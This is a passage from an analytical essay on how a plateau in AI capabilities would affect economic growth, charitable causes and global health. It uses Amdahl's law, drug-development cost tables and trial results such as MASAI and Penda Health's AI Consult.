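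| Tool World (Sytsma) | Research only | 0.2 points (GDP growth) |
| Modest scenario (Korinek and colleagues) | 4% of tasks by 2030 | 0.2 points in the final year |
| Plateau illustration | 14%, 30% or 50% of tasks after twenty years | 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 points |

Some mainstream estimates are higher. Goldman Sachs has projected that AI will add 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade, because it expects investors to fund whatever works and obstacles to be overcome. The gain would total about 15%, close to the top of the plateau range before the conversion, but in half the time.

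### Weak links

AI can make some tasks almost free and still add little to total output if other work can't expand as quickly. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5, which means that when the relative price of a task falls by 10%, people want only about 5% more of it. For example, a hospital with free paperwork has little use for ten times as much of it and still needs nurses.

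Suppose AI takes over tasks that account for a fifth of spending, and everything else stays the same. If x is the output of those tasks compared with today, an elasticity of 0.5 gives:

total output = 1 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2/x)

Doubling the output of these tasks raises the total by 11%, and increasing it tenfold raises the total by 22%. Even unlimited output from these tasks raises the total by only 25%, because 1 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 1.25.

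That limit assumes that nobody changes jobs. If the fifth of the workforce that used to do these tasks moved into the remaining work and did it equally well, output there would rise by a quarter, and the total would reach 1.25 × 1.25, or about 1.56. More than half of the possible gain therefore depends on these workers changing jobs, which may take years of retraining.

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, applies the same elasticity to skills within a firm. In its example, a worker who scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing has an overall competence of only 1.8. Unlimited coding skill would raise that to just 2, but raising the writing score to 2 would take it to 3.3. A late-2026 model that is superb at mathematics but mediocre at judging its own work is similarly limited by its weaker skill.

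The paper also treats coordination as a separate ability and argues that AI's weakness at it helps explain why such fast progress has changed the economy so little. In one set of tests from 2025, teams of AI agents failed on between 41% and 87% of tasks. Newer models probably do better, but the paper reports that OpenAI researchers still find it hard to get thousands of agents to divide up work productively.

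Weak links matter less on a plateau than these examples might suggest, because the gain per use is moderate. The exact version of the formula reduces the bottom row of the plateau table only from 0.79 to 0.76 points a year. Weak links would matter far more if AI made tasks nearly free. The elasticity is also uncertain, with estimates ranging from below one to above one, and there is no ceiling if it is above one.

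Over several decades, though, a low elasticity would shift spending towards the work that AI helps least. As software and accounting became cheaper, a growing share of income would go to care and teaching, which would still take about as many hours as before. Arnon instead expects the sectors most exposed to AI to keep growing faster than the rest, and therefore projects a small permanent boost to growth. If spending shifts towards care and teaching, that boost may never appear.

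### How fast the tools could spread

How long the tools take to spread affects the annual gain on a plateau, but not the total. With m at 0.30, the tools would add about 0.9 points a year if they spread fully within ten years. If they took forty years, they would add about a quarter of a point a year, which would be hard to see in national statistics.

Electrification took about forty years and computerisation about twenty. When electricity came to factories, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts. The big gains came later, when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the floor to suit the work. This often required a new building and managers who knew how to run it.

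Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the delay between adopting a technology and seeing results the productivity J-curve. When a firm adopts a new technology, its staff spend months on training, cleaning up data and redesigning procedures. National statistics include those hours but omit most of the value of what the staff build, so measured productivity stalls or dips before it rises. A plateau might shorten this phase, because firms could redesign their work around a stable set of tools without worrying that next year's model would make the effort pointless.

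Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, expect AI's effects to take decades even if capabilities keep rising quickly. Researchers first develop a method, companies then turn it into products, people learn to use them, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Different factors limit the speed of each stage. Safety is one of the strictest limits where mistakes can kill someone or send them to prison, because a tool that is right most of the time may still be too unreliable to use. Many of the later obstacles don't depend on how good the AI is. US air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the harm from delaying upgrades is obvious.

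Radiology shows how slowly a profession can change. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan points out that forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. This doesn't seem to be because radiologists have a particular ability that AI lacks. He also notes that AI can pass the bar exam, but that a lawyer's daily work isn't answering exam questions.

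If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a plateau would cost the economy little at first, because hospitals and courts would spend the next ten or twenty years learning to use the AI of 2026 even if something better existed. The loss would come later, once they had caught up and had no better AI to adopt.

Chatbots are the best evidence that AI could spread quickly. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, faster than almost any earlier product, according to Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*. By the second half of 2024, less than two years after its launch, 26% of US workers used generative AI at work. Arnon finds that earlier technologies such as the personal computer and the internet took about a decade to reach 40% to 50% of workers. AI had a head start because people already owned the phones and computers it runs on.

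Narayanan cites figures that put the share of US adults using generative AI at 40%, but the share of work hours involving it at only 0.5% to 3.5%. If it cut the time needed for that work by 25%, labour productivity would rise by 0.1% to 0.9% in total.

A better argument for fast diffusion is that AI can help to install itself. A coding agent can connect an old database to a new program, and a chatbot can fill in compliance forms, whereas electricity could not rewire a factory. AI Frontiers raises this possibility, and the argument is probably right where the obstacle is a shortage of skilled labour. AI helps much less where the obstacle is a decision that people have to make. It can draft a hospital's safety case in an afternoon, but people must still decide who is liable when it misses a tumour. Developers also still send people to do some of the installation. OpenAI's engineers, for example,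 have helped the tractor maker John Deere set up tools that advise farmers on pesticides.

Twenty years is therefore a reasonable average, but sectors differ widely. Software firms and banks may get most of the benefit within ten years, while hospitals, schools and courts could need thirty or more.

### Adoption and jobs so far

In late 2025, 18% of US firms, mostly larger ones, used AI, and they employed 32% of workers. Korinek and colleagues put d at only 0.10 for mid-2026, because firms that use AI use it for few tasks and only some of the time. Multiplying 0.10 by their m of 0.14 gives the share of all work that involved AI, about 1.4%, which is within Narayanan's range. With a gain of 0.30 per use, AI would have raised total factor productivity by about a quarter of one percent since 2024.

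An effect that small is hard to distinguish from the economy's ordinary fluctuations, so the lack of a visible productivity boom is weak evidence that AI will never produce one. Korinek and colleagues note that the muted data so far fit both a modest future and the early stage of an extreme one, and their scenarios diverge mainly after 2027. Anthropic reports that some economists who reviewed the work thought even the modest scenario understated what was already visible.

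The US job market also shows little sign of mass displacement. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Imas and colleagues find no large effects on employment yet, but describe leaner start-ups and steady or rising demand for experienced managers.

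Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month in a labour force of roughly 170 million. The count is rough, since some firms may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and others may cut jobs because of AI without saying so. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its trend. If AI plateaued, many of those jobs could disappear, because companies would have less reason to build larger data centres.

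The effects are clearer in the most exposed jobs. Office and administrative support, which includes customer service, comes first in Arnon's ranking, with 76% of tasks open to automation. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that call centre employment worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of chatbots, though the timing alone doesn't prove chatbots caused it. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who left found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

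The decline isn't universal. *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that contact centres and business process firms in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025, by their industry association's count. Where call centre employment has fallen, it has fallen by only about 2% a year since the peak, even though call centres should be among the easiest places to use AI. The work consists of speech and text, much of it follows a script, and most mistakes are easy to fix.

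## What decides whether AI tools help a long-term cause?

How much AI helps a cause depends on whether it helps with the steps that take most of the time and money. Estimates of AI's effect on the whole economy are of limited use to a charity that buys bednets or campaigns against factory farming, because they average over thousands of kinds of work.

### Splitting a cause into steps

Most long-term causes involve some of seven steps: finding out what might work, designing it, testing it, getting it approved, manufacturing it, delivering it, and persuading others to accept or pay for it. For example, a campaign to change a law involves no manufacturing, and a bednet programme can skip the design step because the net already exists. The table is a rough guide to which steps the models of late 2026 help with.

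| Step | Where AI helps most | What usually stays slow |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out | Reading papers, analysing data | Collecting new data in the field |
| Designing | Proposing and screening options on a computer | Learning which options work in reality |
| Testing | Planning trials, analysing results | Recruiting people, waiting for effects |
| Approval | Drafting and checking applications | Decisions by officials |
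| Manufacture | Planning, spotting faults | Building plants, buying materials |
| Delivery | Forecasting stock, planning routes | Transport, staff, home visits |
| Persuading people | Drafting and translating messages | Trust, habit, opposing interests |

Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, says in its *Request for Proposals* for work on global health and AI that it expects AI to dramatically speed up literature reviews and molecular design. It expects much less change in laboratory work, clinical trials, regulatory review and the scaling up of manufacturing.

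### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer scientist Gene Amdahl pointed out that making one part of a computer system faster helps only to the extent that the system uses that part. The same holds for any project whose steps follow one another. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

The formula compares the old time, set to 1, with the new time. The work that AI doesn't speed up still takes 1 − p, and the rest now takes p/s.

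A ten-year vaccine project might consist of three years of laboratory work and seven years of trials and approval. If AI made the laboratory work ten times faster, that work would take 0.3 years and the whole project would take 7.3 years, which is only 1.37 times faster. Even if the laboratory work took no time, the project would take seven years.

An AI plateau would add surprisingly little time to a project like this. Once laboratory work is ten times faster, further improvements in AI there can save at most four more months. Cutting the time for trials and approval by a quarter would save 21 months.

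The example is close to real averages. *Developing new health technologies for neglected diseases* estimates that a simple vaccine takes 3.4 years before human trials and 6.1 years in them, and that a complex one takes 3.3 and 9.2 years. *Risk in Vaccine Research and Development Quantified* (Pronker, Weenen and colleagues, 2013) found an average of 10.7 years from the preclinical phase onwards.

Amdahl's law is easy to misuse because real projects don't run strictly in sequence, as *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) notes when it applies the formula to hardware design. For example, a company can build its vaccine factory during the last trial. Building the factory faster would then save money but no time, unless it would otherwise have been finished after the trial.

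Much of a project's time is also spent waiting. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius et al., 2025) cites a study in which peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spend only about six hours on a paper in each round. AI that reads the paper in a minute would save those hours, but the rest of the 17 weeks would remain until journals change how they work. They could do that without better AI, and a plateau would give them decades to do it.

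Hebenstreit and colleagues add a term for time that nothing can shorten. Their example is a 36-month research project with 24 months of mental work, nine months of laboratory work and three months of waiting for cells or animals to grow. Doubling the speed of the mental and laboratory work, which they thought the AI of 2025 could do, would cut the project to 19.5 months. If mental work became 100 times faster and laboratory work 25 times faster, the project would take 3.6 months, and the biological wait would make up 83% of that time, up from 8% of the original 36 months.

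The team also asked eight senior biomedical researchers about the extreme speed-ups. Seven thought the figure for running experiments was too high, and seven said the same about generating hypotheses. Models have improved a lot since 2025, so the doubt about hypotheses may be out of date. The doubt about experiments should hold up better, because better software doesn't make cells grow faster.

### Better attempts instead of faster ones

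Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) contrasts it with Gustafson's law, a 1988 reply based on the observation that people with faster tools often take on more work. A laboratory that became ten times faster could still spend its three years and examine ten times as many vaccine candidates. The project would not end sooner, but a better candidate might go into the trials.

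In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) divide research into asking questions, generating ideas, designing and testing, and multiply the productivity of the four stages together. Taken literally, their model implies that doubling the productivity of any one stage doubles total output, a far larger gain than Amdahl's law predicts. The two can be reconciled because the durations of steps add up, so speeding up one step saves at most the time it took, but the quality of an early step affects how much every later step achieves.

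Vaccine costs illustrate the difference. By the figures in *Developing new health technologies for neglected diseases*, a simple vaccine candidate has about a 9% chance of getting from the laboratory through all three phases of trials. Each success costs about $407 million, including spending on the candidates that fail. Making the laboratory stage ten times cheaper would reduce this cost by 16%. Better candidates that raised the pass rate in the final trials from 71% to 90% would reduce it by 21%, even with no laboratory savings.

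Nobody knows whether present AI can raise pass rates that much. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has speculated that trials might take a year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, calls this common view flawed because a lack of intelligence is rarely the main barrier. The barriers quoted in Marginal Revolution's post of the same name (2026) include recruiting perhaps 1,000 patients at ten sites, satisfying unclear rules, shipping temperature-sensitive vials and, in chronic diseases, waiting years for the outcomes that matter. Slow trials also delay drug design, because AI needs data from early human studies to learn which drugs work.

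### The same sum for money

Amdahl's law also applies to costs if p is a share of spending and s is how many times cheaper that part becomes. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) describes a $276 million grant for bednets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the charity evaluator's largest. About $180 million is for buying nets, $54 million for a possible second campaign in five provinces, $35 million for managing distribution in some provinces and $9 million for surveys of whether people received and used the nets. GiveWell expects the Global Fund, an international health funder, to add about $115 million for delivery, which would bring the total to about $391 million.

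AI can't replace the nets or carry them to villages. A generous assumption is that it could make all the surveys and a fifth of the delivery work ten times cheaper. Those tasks cost $39 million, or 10% of the total, so the programme would save about $35 million, or 9%. The true figure is probably much lower, since somebody still has to visit the households. But even a small percentage saving matters at this scale. GiveWell expects the grant to prevent 67,000 deaths, and at that average rate another $35 million would prevent about 8,500 more.

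This sum misses the value of spending the money in the right places. In GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*, analysts compared households on either side of province borders where only one side had recently received nets. They found that more than 80% of infants slept under a net just after a campaign, about 50% two years later and about 20% after three years. This supported earlier evidence that nets there wear out quickly, and GiveWell decided to fund campaigns every 24 months instead of every 30 in up to five of the worst-affected provinces. Analysis is a tiny part of the cost of a bednet programme, but here it helped direct $54 million.

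### Four possible outcomes

AI accelerates a cause if the benefits arrive sooner, and makes it cheaper if the same money achieves more. It often does one without the other. Cheaper surveys would stretch a bednet budget, but the next campaign would not happen any sooner. A faster laboratory brings the vaccine forward by 27%, but it would save no money if the staff cost as much as before.

AI leaves a cause unaffected if the gain is too small to change anyone's plans, even though the people working on it may use AI every day for tasks like writing emails and minutes. It makes a cause harder if success becomes less likely or more expensive than it would have been without AI.

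The last outcome is most likely in contests, where both sides get the tools. In a simple model of a contest, each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort:

chance of winning = own effort ÷ (own effort + opponents' effort)

Suppose an animal charity puts in one unit of effort against an industry's three, which gives it a 25% chance of winning a vote. If AI doubles what the charity can do and the industry doesn't use it, the chance rises to 40%. If AI doubles what both sides can do, the chance stays at 25%. If AI triples what the industry can do, because it has more data and staff, but only doubles what the charity can do, the chance falls to 18%. Even then, the charity's staff would find AI very useful, and they would be worse off if they alone gave it up. So campaigners' reports that AI saves them time are weak evidence that it helps their cause.

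AI can also make a cause harder to advance when nobody opposes it. *How AI could slow scientific progress* compares speeding up the production of research papers to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth causes the delay. If a funder's staff can assess 100 proposals a month and AI helps applicants send 200, the backlog grows by 100 every month, and good proposals wait longer. Staff could use AI to assess proposals, but only if it can tell which ones are good, and current models are relatively weak at judging open-ended work.

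### The value of the next dollar

AI can advance a cause without making donations to it more valuable. The value of a further donation is how much good it would do, given what everyone else already does. If AI can summarise the medical literature almost for free, medical research benefits, but a grant that pays people to write summaries becomes nearly worthless. AI can also set a cause back while making donations to it more valuable. If AI made it easier to learn how to build a biological weapon, the world would be less safe, but money for restricting the ingredients might do more good than before, because lack of knowledge would no longer stop an attacker.

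Cheaper analysis can make scarce fieldwork more valuable. Suppose a useful finding requires a $100,000 survey and $100,000 of analysis. A million dollars then buys five findings. If AI cuts the cost of the analysis to $10,000, the same million buys nine. The survey work is worth more because each dollar spent on it now needs only ten cents of analysis to be useful, rather than a dollar.

GiveWell reports in a September 2026 podcast summary that an AI model, with human oversight, catches errors in its cost-effectiveness models that staff used to look for by hand. Meanwhile, GiveWell is paying for blood tests in Burkina Faso to check whether caregivers give children the later doses of a malaria medicine at home. Its researchers also followed surveyors in Uganda and Nigeria, who worked long days under time pressure and were more likely to skip hard-to-reach households. Health programmes may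 miss the same households, and better analysis can't fully make up for not having visited them.

AI has been less useful to GiveWell for critiquing its research. GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes a test on six areas of its grantmaking that produced some useful questions, such as whether better housing explains part of the fall in deaths that researchers credit to bednets. In the 2026 summary, GiveWell still reports less success with critiques than with finding errors.

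AI makes fieldwork more valuable only while AI tools depend on the data it collects. Coefficient Giving suggests that organisations could run much cheaper randomised trials by using mobile money, satellite and government data. Where these records can answer the question, paying for door-to-door surveys would make less sense. The funder also invites proposals to work out which data AI would make more valuable. Its call for proposals is about transformative AI, but both ideas apply just as well to current tools.

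Other donors' money can change the value of the next dollar far more than AI does. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) lowers the funder's bar for global health grants from about 2,000x to about 1,000x, mainly because the funder expects more funding in future. The new bar requires a grant to save a year of healthy life for every $100, so the weakest grants accepted now do about half as much good per dollar as before. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that GiveWell also lowered its bar, from eight to six times its benchmark. By comparison, the generous estimate of how much AI could save on bednets was 9%.

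Coefficient Giving names AI as a secondary reason to spend sooner, since transformative AI could make the world so rich that it needs less aid later. This reason largely disappears on a plateau, where AI would make the economy perhaps 5% to 17% larger over two decades. The expected money is also uncertain, because much of it depends on very volatile assets. If a plateau lowered the share prices of AI companies, donors who own those shares would have less to give, and everyone else's next dollar would do more good.

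### Which projects resist being solved by AI

In 2025 Clatterbuck and a co-author who writes as arvomm, both then working with the research organisation Rethink Priorities, argued against dismissing every cause except AI. They responded to three claims: that a well-behaved superintelligence will solve the world's other problems, that a badly behaved one will make those problems irrelevant by killing everyone, and that AI will change so much that donors should save their money until things settle down.

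Clatterbuck and arvomm start by identifying the kinds of progress a project needs, which may be scientific, cultural, political or economic. A project is harder for AI to solve if it needs several kinds that don't depend on one another. In their example, HIV, scientists developed extraordinary treatments, but political changes in the United States then removed much of the money and infrastructure for delivering them. Clatterbuck and arvomm cite an estimate that such political failures will cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030.

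The more requirements a project has, the less AI raises its chance of success by guaranteeing one of them. A project with four independent requirements, each with a 70% chance of being met, has a 24% chance of success. If AI guaranteed the scientific requirement, that chance would rise to only 34%. If the project needed only the science, its chance would rise from 70% to 100%.

They then ask whether AI is useful for each kind of progress, and whether it will also help the cause's opponents. They are most confident about science and much less so about culture and politics. Meat companies, for example, can use AI to make factory farming more profitable, while efforts to fight malaria face no comparable opponent. They also consider how soon a project produces results, because AI has less time to overtake one that does so within a year or two.

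Most of this still holds if AI stays at its late-2026 level. Political obstacles and well-equipped opponents don't depend on superintelligence, and present models, too, are stronger in science than in politics. The case for waiting becomes much weaker, because no great change is coming to make today's plans obsolete. The point about timing partly reverses, because a reform campaign that needs thirty years looks risky if superintelligence may arrive in five, but has time to succeed on a plateau.

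Counting requirements is crude, though, because it doesn't show which one takes most of the time or money, and we need to know that to apply Amdahl's law. The requirements may also be less independent than they look. In a discussion of the essay, one of its authors accepted that eating habits might change quite quickly if meat substitutes became far cheaper than meat, but was very unsure about this. If so, a large enough scientific success could remove part of the cultural obstacle.

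In the sharpest objection, a reader argued that the essay had answered the wrong question. The reader said that the usual case for working on AI is that it "outweighs" other causes, meaning it matters so much more that they can keep all their value and still be a worse use of money, and that few people claim AI "undercuts" those causes by making work on them useless.

The authors replied that comparing whole causes was too large a task for one essay, so they had chosen a narrower question. They also doubted that AI always outweighs everything else. They thought some large projects on factory farming or climate change might have huge effects in areas where AI will do little, and that AI could make other projects more valuable, such as controls on the ingredients of biological weapons. The reader accepted that such cases might exist but expected them to be rare.

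The objection is good if transformative AI is close, and the reply doesn't really defeat it, because AI work could still be the better choice most of the time, despite a few exceptions. If AI plateaus, the objection is much weaker. AI work outweighs other causes mainly because future systems might transform the world or end it, and the models of late 2026 are unlikely to do either. Preventing their misuse would still be worth funding, but it would have to compete with vaccines and bednets on how much good the next dollar does.

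## What would change in medicine and global health?

If AI plateaued, it would still make new drugs somewhat cheaper, bring them to patients a little sooner and help clinicians make better decisions. Developing a drug would take most of the ten years it takes now, because AI mainly speeds up the early laboratory work. The health gains from better decisions would also be limited, since a correct diagnosis helps only if the patient then gets the right treatment.

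### From target to approval

Drug development usually begins with a target, a molecule in the body or in a germ that researchers think drives a disease. The researchers look for a compound that acts on the target and test it in cells and animals. Phase I trials then check safety and dose in small groups of people, phase II trials test for signs that the drug works in patients, and phase III trials test it in larger groups. The company then applies for approval from a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

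*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimates how long each stage of drug development takes, what it costs and how many candidates pass it, using data from 2000 to 2018 that include thousands of trial contracts.

| Stage | Months until the next stage | Cost per candidate (2018 dollars) | Candidates that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
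| Preclinical | 31 | $12 million | 68% |
| Phase I | 17 | $7 million | 60% |
| Phase II | 27 | $21 million | 36% |
| Phase III | 26 | $89 million | 66% |
| FDA review | 16 | $3 million | 88% |

The times in the table add up to 117 months, or just under ten years. Of every 100 candidates that enter preclinical testing, 68 reach human trials, about 41 reach phase II, 15 reach phase III and eight or nine reach the market. Preclinical discovery can take longer than the table shows. *Accelerating Therapeutics for Opportunities in Medicine* gives five and a half years as typical.

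### Cheaper discovery or fewer failures

Each approved drug has to pay for the failures too, so the cost of a stage per approved drug is:

cost per candidate ÷ chance of approval from the start of that stage

A candidate entering phase II has a 0.359 × 0.655 × 0.883 = 0.208 chance of approval, so phase II costs $21 million ÷ 0.208, or about $101 million, per approved drug. Repeating this calculation for every stage and adding the results gives $454 million, including $139 million for preclinical work. Sertkaya and colleagues get a higher total, $516 million, mainly because they include studies that companies run after approval. Other published estimates range from $314 million to $4.46 billion, so the percentages below are more reliable than the dollar amounts.

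| Change | Cost per approved drug | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | $454 million | |
| Preclinical work costs half as much | $385 million | 15% |
| Phase II success rises from 36% to 50% | $370 million | 18% |
| Phase II success doubles to 72% | $306 million | 33% |

Investors could have earned a return elsewhere, so money spent early in a ten-year project costs them more than money spent late. This makes cheaper discovery worth more than it first appears. At the 11% annual rate that Sertkaya and colleagues use, halving preclinical costs saves about 21%, roughly the same as raising phase II success to 50%.

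Still, phase II is the better place to improve. Halving the cost of discovery doubles the number of candidates per dollar, but the equivalent change in phase II, doubling the share of candidates that pass, would save far more. A co-author of a recent review of the field reaches the same conclusion in the Timmerman Report, a biotech newsletter, after modelling equal improvements across the whole process. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2021) had already argued that clinical success rates matter most. Szalay overstates the savings in an OECD publication, writing that 20% fewer failures at every step would halve the cost of a project. On the figures above, it would save about a third.

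Fewer failures also mean fewer patients in trials of drugs that don't work. A typical candidate needs about 470 patients in phase II. That comes to about 2,300 patients per approved drug at today's success rate, and would fall to about 1,600 at a 50% success rate. Halving the cost of discovery wouldn't change this number. If trial patients are the bottleneck, cheaper discovery gives companies more candidates to choose from but not many more approved drugs.

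### AI-designed drugs in human trials

As of October 2026, no AI-discovered or AI-designed drug had full FDA approval, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest was zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug which the agency expected to rule on in early 2027. Whether it counts as an AI drug is disputed, because Nimbus, which discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation.

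Primack and Rychlewski (2026) report in *AI is not yet driving drug development* that investors have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade. They also cover a review in Nature Reviews Drug Discovery, *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), which calls AI's clinical impact so far "disappointingly limited". AI has become good at finding candidates, but those candidates fail in phase II much as other drugs do.

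The best-known example is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs that no existing drug reverses. AI helped find both the target and the molecule. The team took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate ready for preclinical development, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. Insilico's *AI Meets IPF* gives 30 months from the start of the project to human trials. That is about three years less than is typical, but companies seldom publicize their slow projects, so this one may not be representative.

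*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the phase 2a trial, which randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. Safety was the main outcome. Between 72% and 83% of patients in each dosing group had at least one adverse event, compared with 71% on placebo. The amount of air patients could breathe out after a full breath rose by an average of 98 ml in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 ml in the 17 on placebo.

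The gap of about 119 ml is encouraging, but its margin of error, calculated roughly from the published confidence intervals, is slightly larger than the gap itself. Lung function was only a secondary outcome, the highest dose was one of three schedules, and twelve weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years. Xu and colleagues conclude that the drug needs larger and longer trials.

The most-cited analysis of success rates, by Jayatunga and colleagues, covers 75 AI-discovered compounds that have entered trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports the counts behind that analysis's percentages, with 21 of 24 compounds succeeding in phase I and four of ten in phase II. The phase I rate is well above the usual one, and the phase II rate is ordinary. But with only ten compounds, the true phase II rate could be anywhere from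 about 12% to 74%, which is consistent with AI nearly doubling phase II success or reducing it.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible explanation for the pattern. Phase I mostly tests properties of the molecule, such as whether the body tolerates it, and AI is good at designing molecules with favourable properties. Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which depends on biology that nobody understands well enough. The phase I advantage is open to question, though. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites the objection that most AI programmes work on established biology, where safety problems are less likely anyway. If the advantage is real and lasts, it would cut the cost of an approved drug by about 13%.

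Several drugs developed with AI have failed. Bilodeau (2026) writes in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that a Verge Genomics drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, didn't get beyond an early trial. Schrödinger stopped work on a drug after two treatment-related deaths, according to IntuitionLabs. Most drug candidates fail, so a handful of cases is weak evidence against AI. A bigger problem with all this evidence is its age. Drugs that reach phase II today began with tools from several years ago, and results for drugs designed with late-2026 models will mostly arrive in the 2030s. Those models may choose targets better, but no trial has yet shown this.

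### Better decisions and better health

AI can reach patients much sooner as a tool for clinicians than through new drugs, which take ten years to develop. The largest randomised trial of such a tool is MASAI, a Swedish study of breast cancer screening. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them read it.

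Earlier results from the trial showed that AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44% and increased the number of cancers found by 29% (ICT&health, *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers*, 2026). The increase alone could mean that AI finds more harmless tumours. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) therefore compared rates of interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one. Among nearly 106,000 women, the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without.

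The trial tested whether screening with AI was acceptably close to standard screening, and found that it was. The lower rate of interval cancers could be chance, since the confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.65 to 1.18. Screening with AI did catch clearly more of the cancers, 80.5% against 73.8%, with no more false alarms. The interval cancer rate is a better indicator of health outcomes than the number of tumours found, but it doesn't measure deaths. The best-supported benefit is that a country short of radiologists could screen the same number of women with far less of the radiologists' time.

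Penda Health, a private network of clinics in Kenya, has tested a tool called AI Consult, which reads what a clinician types into a patient's record and automatically gives advice. A study of 39,849 visits found that clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) then tested whether patients also got better. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year medical diploma, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

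Clinicians with the tool had 74% higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 71% higher odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. But they were no better at prescribing antibiotics or malaria drugs accurately, or at diagnosing high blood pressure or child malnutrition.

One reason is that clinicians often didn't follow the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and rated 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians fully followed about 20% and ignored 23%. A better model could improve the advice, but that was a smaller problem than getting people to follow it. There were also bottlenecks later in care, as fewer than a quarter of patients with newly diagnosed high blood pressure started treatment, whether or not their clinician had AI.

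The tool also had little room to improve outcomes, because about 98% of patients did well anyway. Agweyu and colleagues add that Penda already had regular audits and peer review, so the tool might help more in weaker clinics. The tool ran on GPT-4o, which is much older than the models of late 2026.

The tool is so cheap that even a small benefit would justify it. The AI cost four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient. If the trial's best estimate of five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients is right, each failure avoided costs about $8 in model fees, excluding staff training and software. A trial would need more than 100,000 patients to measure an effect on deaths or hospital stays. Such a trial is hard to justify while each model becomes outdated within months, but if AI plateaued, its results would stay useful for years.

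Patients who consult AI on their own may gain less. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which people who asked AI about medical symptoms made no better decisions than people who used other methods, such as an internet search. The trial used older models than those available now.

| Randomised trial | Effect on decisions | Effect on health |
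|---|---|---|
| MASAI (Gommers and colleagues) | More cancers caught, less reading work | Interval cancers no more common, possibly rarer |
| AI Consult (Agweyu and colleagues) | Better diagnoses and plans on paper, same prescribing | No clear change in treatment failures |
| Oxford (Reuters) | No better than other methods | No evidence, as it tested decisions only |

### Malaria and tuberculosis

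Drugs against infections are cheaper and less risky to develop than most. In Sertkaya and colleagues' figures, about half of them pass phase II, compared with 36% of all drugs, and about 16% get from preclinical testing to approval. Researchers can grow many germs in a dish and see whether a compound kills them, which predicts success in patients better than laboratory tests do for diseases such as dementia. Halving preclinical costs would cut the cost of developing these drugs by about 15%, the same as for drugs in general.

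For malaria, AI can help chemists find compounds that kill resistant parasites and help vaccine designers choose which parts of the parasite to target. The trials then have to follow the malaria season. Testing whether a vaccine's protection lasts for three seasons takes three years, however quickly the team can analyse the data. After approval, factories have to produce millions of doses, donors have to pay for them, and health workers have to find the same children several times.

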